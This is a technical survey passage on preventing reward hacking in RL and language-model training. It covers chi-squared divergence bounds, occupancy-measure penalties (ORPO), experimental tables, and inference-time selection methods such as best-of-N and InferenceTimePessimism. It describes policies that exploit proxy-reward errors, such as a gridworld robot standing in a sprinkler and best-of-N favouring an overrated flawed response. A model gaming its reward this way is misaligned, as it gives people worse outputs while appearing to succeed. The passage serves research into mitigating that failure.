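This requirement is weaker than avoiding overoptimization. A policy's true reward can rise, peak and then lose most of its gains, and this doesn't count as hacking as long as the reward stays above the reference policy's.

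Learned rewards also fit the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error under π_ref is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

### The bound and the penalty it implies

Take first the case where the policy gives one response to each prompt. Let G_proxy and G_true be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under π_ref. For any policy that avoids responses π_ref never gives, Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues says that

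G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

Their χ² omits the factor of one half, so it equals 2 · D_χ², or C^π − 1.

With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a coverage coefficient of 2 has χ² = 1, so if it gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward, it gains at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations of true reward. With a coefficient of 5, √χ² is 2 and the subtracted term grows to 1.2. The bound then allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.25 standard deviations when the proxy reward rises by 1.

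The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the bound on reward-model errors, to the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward. The mean square of that difference under π_ref is 1 − r². The same inequality shows that G_proxy can never exceed √χ². So the question is how much of the largest possible proxy gain a policy achieves for the distance it has moved:

| Correlation r | Share of the largest possible proxy gain needed to rule out hacking | Largest guaranteed true gain at χ² = 1 |
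|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.72 |

To make the bound as large as possible, we maximize

average proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

If the proxy has a standard deviation of 2 and r = 0.8, then λ = 1.2. The reference policy has no gain and no penalty, so the best policy under this objective is guaranteed a true reward at least as high as the reference policy's and cannot be hacking. Setting λ requires estimating r, which means someone has to judge the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The most cautious choice is to set λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation, but then no policy can score higher than π_ref under the objective.

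The penalty here is the square root of chi-squared, unlike the penalty in χPO and χ²-RLHF. The marginal penalty on a response is (λ/√χ²) · (z − 1), the same as for a plain chi-squared penalty with β = λ/√χ². At λ = 1.2, that β is 12 when χ² is 0.01 and 0.12 when χ² is 100. The square-root penalty therefore constrains the policy strongly when departures are small and less strongly as it moves away.

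The penalty can even keep the policy exactly at π_ref. Suppose 70% of the proxy's variance comes from differences between prompts, which no policy can change. The proxy gain is then at most √0.3, or about 0.55, per unit of √χ². At r = 0.8 the penalty is 0.6 per unit, so π_ref maximizes the penalized objective, even if the proxy ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there are problems like this, where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

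### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked what the worst true reward could be, given only its correlation with the proxy. Their answer is a tighter bound:

G_true ≥ r · G_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²).

This bound comes from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's departure from π_ref likewise splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part of size √(χ² − G_proxy²) that does not. Only the second part can lower the true reward. In the example with χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this bound raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.375 to 0.46. The two bounds reach zero at the same point, so they rule out hacking for the same policies.

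Under plain chi-squared regularization, the best policy for a single prompt has a density ratio of 1 + (proxy reward − average proxy reward)/β, provided that no response's probability falls to zero. The ratio's difference from 1 is proportional to the proxy reward's difference from its average, so χ² = G_proxy² and the harmful part of the formula is zero. The true gain is then r · G_proxy, which is positive for any positive correlation, however wrong the proxy is about particular responses. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because its density ratio is exponential in the proxy reward.

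This exact result holds only if β is large enough to keep every probability above zero. If proxy rewards run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, β must be at least 0.5, and no response can then more than double in probability.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

In a task with many steps, a policy's actions also determine which states it meets later. Its *occupancy measure* records how often it is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

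μ_π(state, action) = (1 − ρ) · Σ ρ^t · P(π is in that state and takes that action at step t).

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, ..., and ρ is a discount factor such as 0.99. Theorem 5.1 holds for these tasks if z is the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. The usual KL penalty instead compares the two policies' actions in the same state.

Laidlaw and colleagues show the difference with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Although one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

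In a simpler case from Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, a policy almost always starts in a good state and can exit to a bad state, from which it never returns. The reference policy exits 1% of the time at each step, and with ρ = 0.99 it spends half its discounted time in the bad state. If a new policy exits 2% of the time, that share rises to 67%, although the KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the good state is only 0.004. With ρ = 0.9999 and exit rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, the share rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is about 100 times smaller. If the proxy wrongly rewards the bad state, the gain in proxy reward can outweigh the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects every f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over steps, regardless of how it is scaled.

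Penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent for a chat model that gives one response to each prompt, because a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Training with an occupancy penalty

Nobody can compute the ratio of occupancy measures directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies visited a given state. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

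1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two records apart. Its ideal output d is log z, so d is 2.3 for a state and action that the current policy produces ten times as often.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the current policy's record.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from each proxy reward.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

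If λ = 0.6 and χ² = 4, the reward for a state-action pair with a ratio of 10 falls by 0.3 · 9 = 2.7.

The exponential again causes numerical problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the amount subtracted in step 4 and ignore the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Training crashed without the clip, but making the clipping threshold ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. Both measures weaken the penalty on the very large ratios where chi-squared differs most from KL. In states that the reference policy never visits, the true penalty would be infinite, but the discriminator's estimate is always finite.

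### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues used a pandemic simulator, a small gridworld and a language model. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. These are the median true rewards over five seeds for the four environments other than the language model, at the best λ for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

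| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
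| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

(The paper's main results list 7.07 and 6.86 for the two KL occupancy penalties in the gridworld, but its appendix contains the better runs shown here.)

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the reward in every environment. In glucose control, applying the penalty to states and actions instead of actions alone improved the true reward by about 25,000, and then switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1,300. Penalizing actions alone brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy in glucose or pandemic control.

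Chi-squared beat KL in all four environments when the penalty covered both states and actions. With a penalty on states alone, KL did better in traffic and pandemic control, though its traffic result had a standard deviation of 22,600, so some seeds must have performed very badly. With a penalty on actions, KL was slightly ahead in three of the four environments.

### The language-model experiment

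The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best chi-squared runs reached a median of 16.94 ± 0.07, and the best KL runs reached 16.81 ± 0.27. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs.

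The clearer advantage of chi-squared regularization was its reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the starting model, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of them hacked the reward. Chi-squared also beat the reference policy at five of the nine values of λ, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it at only two. Similarly, χPO's main advantage over DPO in the summarization experiment was that it tolerated poor settings better.

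The penalties in this experiment were not the ones in the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues added these terms, computed on sampled responses, directly to the training loss:

- Chi-squared: λ · (z + 1/z − 2)
- KL: λ · (log z + 1/z − 1)

Averaged over the policy's responses, the terms equal χ², without a square root, and the KL divergence. Their gradients can differ from those of the divergences, however, because changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. If the code treats the samples as fixed, as is usual for a loss term, the KL term has the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, and the chi-squared term has the gradient of D_χ² plus forward KL. Forward KL penalizes large density ratios even less than the usual KL penalty does, so the experiment may have compared chi-squared with a weaker penalty than the standard one.

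### Choosing λ without the true reward

Each comparison uses the λ that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot measure. Choosing λ this way probably doesn't favour chi-squared, since outside the language-model experiment Laidlaw and colleagues tried 13 or 14 values for KL and only seven for chi-squared. But it makes both penalties look easier to use than they are. In traffic control, the best chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −1,150. Half that λ gave a median of −1,350 with a standard deviation of about 30,000, and a quarter of it gave −54,000.

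Theorem 5.1 is supposed to solve this problem by setting λ from the correlation. However, the best λ for the penalty on states and actions was 0.2 proxy standard deviations in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, and 0.02 in the pandemic simulator. The theorem covers a λ of 0.2 only if the correlation is at least 0.98, and 0.02 only if it is at least 0.9998. The best results therefore probably came from penalties too weak for the guarantee to apply.

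A strong penalty was not always safe in practice either. In glucose control, setting λ to one standard deviation produced a score of −113,300, well below the reference policy's −72,600. The theorem rules this out for a policy that maximizes the objective exactly, so the shortfall must come from errors in the discriminator or training.

Liu, Sun and Zheng turned their tighter bound into a training objective and compared it with ORPO in five environments. They report better worst-case rewards, which their method maximizes, and higher average rewards with less variation over a wide range of correlations. Their method still takes r as an input.

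Some good policies may be unreachable with any penalty of this type. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 4, a hacking policy has 10 at a distance of 2, and a truly better policy has 6 at a distance of 3. The better policy has a lower proxy reward and a larger penalty than the hacking one, so no λ can make it score higher. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) makes the related criticism that suppressing hacking by keeping a policy near a trusted reference conflicts with allowing legitimate improvement.

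Their alternative doesn't use a reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience. It rejects the experience if the behaviour without it scores higher under the agent's current reward estimates. In tests on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. It requires some initial data free of reward hacking.

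### Later uses in language-model training

Recent work on language models has mostly used chi-squared for other purposes. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes the variance of the ratio between the updated policy and the policy that generated the current batch of data, which approximates the chi-squared divergence between the two. The penalty replaces the clipping in PPO-style methods and limits the size of each update. A policy can still drift far from its starting point through many small updates, so the method doesn't address reward hacking the way a penalty tied to a fixed π_ref does. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) includes chi-squared among several divergences for separating responses with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards.

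*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) theoretically analyses penalties for diverging from a reference policy, including a mixture of chi-squared and KL. The divergence enters the analysis through factors that equal 1 for KL, are below 1 for the mixture, and exceed 1 for forward KL.

As of 2026, most implementations use a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which adds that other regularizers often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. No published work seems to have tested a chi-squared occupancy penalty on a language-model agent, the setting where Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to differ from the usual penalty on actions.

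## Can chi-squared regularization work at inference time, without training?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still generate several responses to a prompt and use a reward model to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring response exploits the reward model's errors much as training does. Accepting responses with suitable probabilities instead produces a sample from the chi-squared-regularized policy.

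### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N* draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose π_ref gives a good response 25% of the time, a flawed one 0.1% of the time, and a useless one otherwise. Good responses have a true reward of 0.8 and all others have 0. The reward model is right about everything except the flawed response, which it scores 1, so its mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-N returns the flawed response whenever it turns up:

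| N | Chance of drawing the flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 0.0002 |

Increasing N up to about 20 mostly helps best-of-N find a good response, but increasing it further mostly helps it find the flawed one. The problem is that N controls both how widely the method searches and how far its output can move from π_ref, since best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is under π_ref.

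### Sampling from the chi-squared policy

Huang, Block and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, in which N sets the amount of computation and β sets the caution. It aims for the chi-squared-regularized policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by the weight

w = max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β),

where τ is a cutoff below which responses get no probability. (In the earlier formula for this policy, τ is λ − β.) The weight depends only on the score, so the algorithm never has to compute the probability of a response. It works as follows:

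1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Find the cutoff τ at which their weights average 1. This estimates the normalizing constant.
3. Set M = (R_max − τ)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw up to N new responses and go through them in order, accepting each with probability w/M. Return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from π_ref.

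Step 2 computes τ in one pass through the sorted scores. It starts with J equal to the sum of the scores divided by N, and Z = 1, and sets τ = (J − β)/Z. While τ is not below the lowest remaining score, it drops the response with that score, subtracts the score divided by N from J and 1/N from Z, and recomputes τ.

Suppose the first five responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with β = 0.2 and R_max = 1:

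- With all five, τ = (0.44 − 0.2)/1 = 0.24. This is above 0.1, so the lowest response drops out.
- With four, τ = (0.42 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.275. This is above 0.2, so the next one drops out.
- With three, τ = (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.3. This is below 0.4, so the search stops.

M is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the acceptance probabilities are:

| Score | Weight w | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
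| 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 86% |

If a new response is equally likely to have any of these five scores, the algorithm accepts it 29% of the time. An accepted response scores 0.9 with probability 60%, 0.6 with probability 30% and 0.4 with probability 10%. The chance that the algorithm rejects every response is 19% with five new responses and 0.1% with twenty.

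In the example with the flawed response, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.1 gives a good response 99.4% of the time and the flawed one 0.6%. Its average true reward is 0.795, slightly higher than that of best-of-N at its best N. More draws only bring the output closer to this policy, so the flawed response stays rare at N = 8,192.

Rejection sampling also works for the KL-regularized policy, but it can be impractically slow. It needs roughly as many draws as the target policy's largest density ratio. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that means up to 21 draws for chi-squared and up to 485 million for KL.

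### The bounds

The guarantees bound how far the true reward on a single prompt can fall below that of any comparator policy π*. The bounds depend on the comparator's coverage coefficient C and on ε², the reward model's mean squared error over responses from π_ref.

The lower bound mentioned earlier, a worst-case shortfall of at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), holds when C is at least 16, no matter how much computation a method uses.

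For best-of-N, Huang, Block and colleagues prove an upper bound of

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²), up to constants.

The first term is the risk that no sample is as good as the comparator's responses. The second is the loss from overoptimization, and it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for chi-squared, because a policy that makes no response more than N times as likely as the base policy does has a coverage coefficient of at most N. With the best N, the bound is on the order of (C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring R_max and logarithms.

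InferenceTimePessimism has a bound with the same three terms as χPO's guarantee, with ε as the reward error:

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes each term √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, √(C · ε²) is 0.04, while the best-of-N rate is 0.12. Dividing the reward model's squared error by 100 would reduce these to 0.004 and 0.025. The better rate requires more computation. In the first example, it takes on the order of R_max/β = 400 draws, compared with about 140 for best-of-N, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that any method with the optimal rate needs on the order of 1/ε draws.

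For a fixed β, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N, a property called *scaling-monotonicity*. Quality can still fall as N grows if the algorithm did better than its bound at a smaller N, but it can't fall below the bound. As with χPO, the developer has to choose β without knowing C.

They also prove that best-of-N can't improve on its slower rate in general. The hard problem in this result can depend on N, so the result shows that nobody can choose a good N from C and ε alone, but a developer who tunes N on the actual task might still do better. Best-of-N also reaches nearly the optimal rate if the comparator's *largest* density ratio is about as small as its average one, as it is for the policy that gives only the best quarter of π_ref's responses.

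### Results by task, base model and reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew samples from this pool. The four reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β with the same limit on draws. Each cell lists the relative change in accuracy over the base model, in percent, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N:

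| Base model and task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2.2 / −3.7 | 7.6 / 5.7 | 14.5 / 14.1 | 6.7 / 8.3 |
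| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9 / −4.9 | 9.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 12.7 / 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3 / −1.7 | 14.6 / 12.7 | 35.0 / 37.4 | 24.6 / 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8 / 16.8 | 21.8 / 20.5 | 46.6 / 44.1 | 46.9 / 52.9 |

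The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K, 5 to 11 on MMLU and 3 to 12 on MATH, so many of the differences could be noise. The pattern across reward models is clearer. InferenceTimePessimism did better in 10 of 11 rows with both OASST and GEMMA-RM, but in only four rows with each of the other two. With OASST, best-of-N often did worse than sampling a single response.

The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it used a tuned β while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. Huang, Block and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well. They attribute this to the answers being simply right or wrong. The best policy then draws from π_ref's correct answers in their original proportions, which makes each of them more likely by the same factor, and best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case. They expect a larger difference on tasks with graded quality,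 such as proofs judged on every step. Their small test on 128 AlpacaEval prompts was too noisy to separate the methods.

When the reward model is good, pessimism can hurt performance. With Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM on GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism gained 10 points less than best-of-N, a gap far larger than the standard errors. A small enough β makes the chi-squared policy almost as greedy as best-of-N, so the best β was probably smaller than any tested. On one GSM8K question examined closely, the highest ARMO-RM score for a wrong answer was below the highest score for a correct one. Best-of-N with a large N always gets such a question right.

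The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism was essentially monotonic in N, though avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β. Accuracy dipped slightly at low β, partly because the algorithm was modified for the experiments to return the best-of-N response instead of a random one when it accepted no responses.

### Win rate instead of average reward

Block, who helped invent InferenceTimePessimism, later defended best-of-N with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because people who compare responses never reveal a numerical reward. Sriraman and Block instead use the *win rate*, the probability that the policy's response is truly better than one from π_ref, with ties counting half.

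They also measure the reward model's error differently, by how often it puts two responses from π_ref in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change this *ordering error* or which response best-of-N returns.

By these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee a win-rate shortfall below the order of

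M · (ordering error) + (the share of π* above M · π_ref),

minimized over M. The second term is the part of the comparator's probability that would be lost if no response could become more than M times as likely. Best-of-N achieves this with N slightly larger than M. It does better by this yardstick because the earlier lower bounds relied on rare responses with very large rewards, and such responses have little effect on a win rate.

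A large N still leads to overoptimization, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant. It draws N responses, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. As N grows, this approaches a policy that draws from the top 1/M of π_ref's responses, so its guarantee doesn't get worse.

They then prove that the chi-squared policy can do arbitrarily worse than this variant, even at the best β. Their construction has three responses. With one choice of its parameters, they are:

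| Response | π_ref | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best | 19% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Flawed | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model orders only 2% of pairs wrongly. But it scores the flawed response four times as high as the best one, and the chi-squared weights grow with the score. The variant ignores the size of the difference. With each method at its best setting for win rate, the results are:

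| Method | Gives the best response | Gives the flawed response | Win rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top fifth | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.95 |
| Best-of-12 | 82% | 11% | 77% | 0.85 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.0575 | 83% | 17% | 75% | 0.83 |

A policy that always gives the best response has a win rate of 90.5%. The chi-squared policy's shortfall from that rate is 3.5 times the variant's, and other parameters can make this ratio as large as we like.

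However, the chi-squared policy also has the lowest average true reward in this table, so the change in how performance is measured can't be the whole explanation. The assumption about the reward model matters more. The scores are in nearly the right order, but their values are far off, with a mean squared error of 0.32. Adding a constant to every score would leave the chi-squared policy unchanged and could reduce the error to 0.033. Even then, the three terms of the 2025 guarantee add up to about 1.3. Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the guarantee gives no useful bound for a reward model this inaccurate, and the example doesn't contradict it.

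Which assumption is more realistic depends on the reward model. Bradley–Terry training fits the size of the reward gaps between answers as well as how the model ranks them, but large gaps are hard to estimate from choices, so a model could plausibly get the ranking right and the sizes wrong. Whether win rate or average reward is the better measure depends on the stakes. A policy that gives slightly better answers 95% of the time and dangerous ones 5% of the time still has a win rate of 95%. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ordering error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward.

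When responses are compared with another model's instead of π_ref's, the ordering-error term is multiplied by the largest density ratio between that model and π_ref. This factor could be very large on AlpacaEval, where the other model may be GPT-4.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that no fixed level of caution suits every prompt. The method uses the distribution of a prompt's scores near the maximum of 1. The paper calls this tail *heavy* if many responses score close to 1, and *light* if few do.

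With a heavy tail, a typical response already scores well, so pushing harder toward the top gains little and the paper's bound favours chi-squared weights. With a light tail, a cautious method seldom picks one of the few high-scoring responses, so the bound favours exponential weights, which come from a KL penalty.

To move between the two, they weight each response by

[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/t]^(1/(α − 1)),

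where t is a temperature. As α approaches 1 this becomes exp(r̂/t), and at α = 2 it is linear in the score. At t = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gets 403 times the weight of one that scores 0.3 under the exponential rule, 4.8 times at α = 1.5, and 2.5 times at α = 2. For each prompt, the method estimates the heaviness of the tail from roughly the top √N scores and sets α accordingly, with α = 1.5 for the median prompt. The estimate can be noisy when N is below 50.

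Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, with up to 1,024 draws. They plot true reward against the reward model's score as N grows, and the gains vary by configuration:

- With Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM on MATH, Best-of-Tails did better than all the fixed strategies.
- With Llama-3-3B and LLAMA-RM on MMLU, it matched best-of-N.
- With Gemma-2-2B and GEMMA-RM on GSM8K, it ended up close to the pessimistic method.

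The pessimistic baseline, as Hsu and colleagues define it, is milder than InferenceTimePessimism because it has no cutoff τ. At α = 2, its weights give exactly the chi-squared policy with β equal to t plus the average score. If the average score is 0.5, β is at least 0.5, and no response can more than double in probability at any temperature. Hsu and colleagues found that the baseline stopped improving early as N grew, which this limit may partly explain.

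Best-of-Tails is also in tension with the coverage argument. When the score distribution has a light tail, high-scoring responses are rare under π_ref, so their scores are the least reliable, and the shape of the distribution doesn't show whether those scores are correct. Best-of-Tails therefore optimizes the reward most aggressively on the prompts where an overrated response could do the most harm, which makes sense only if the reward model is accurate there.

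### Penalizing the reward estimate itself

A chi-squared penalty treats two responses with the same score alike, even if the reward model's score is reliable for one and not the other. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers each response's score by an estimate of its uncertainty, then applies best-of-N to the adjusted scores.

This estimate comes from a small network trained on typical responses from the base model. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its middle layers computes for a response. It predicts poorly for responses unlike those in its training data, so its squared prediction error serves as the penalty. A rare rewording of an ordinary answer can keep its score if its features resemble those of typical responses. Training requires prompts but no labels, and scoring a response takes about as much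 compute as running the reward model again.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | Best-of-N at its best N | Best-of-N at N = 512 | Score minus penalty at N = 512 | Penalty alone at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
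| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 points, slightly above the highest accuracy best-of-N reached at any N. A version that trained the network to predict random features instead of the reward model's features did much worse, reaching at most 74.9% at N = 512.

The last column is for a method that ignores the score and returns the most typical response, meaning the one with the smallest prediction error. This method worked better than giving any weight to OASST's scores on both tasks outside the predictor's training data, so the combined method's gains on those tasks don't show that it can tell good unusual responses from bad ones.
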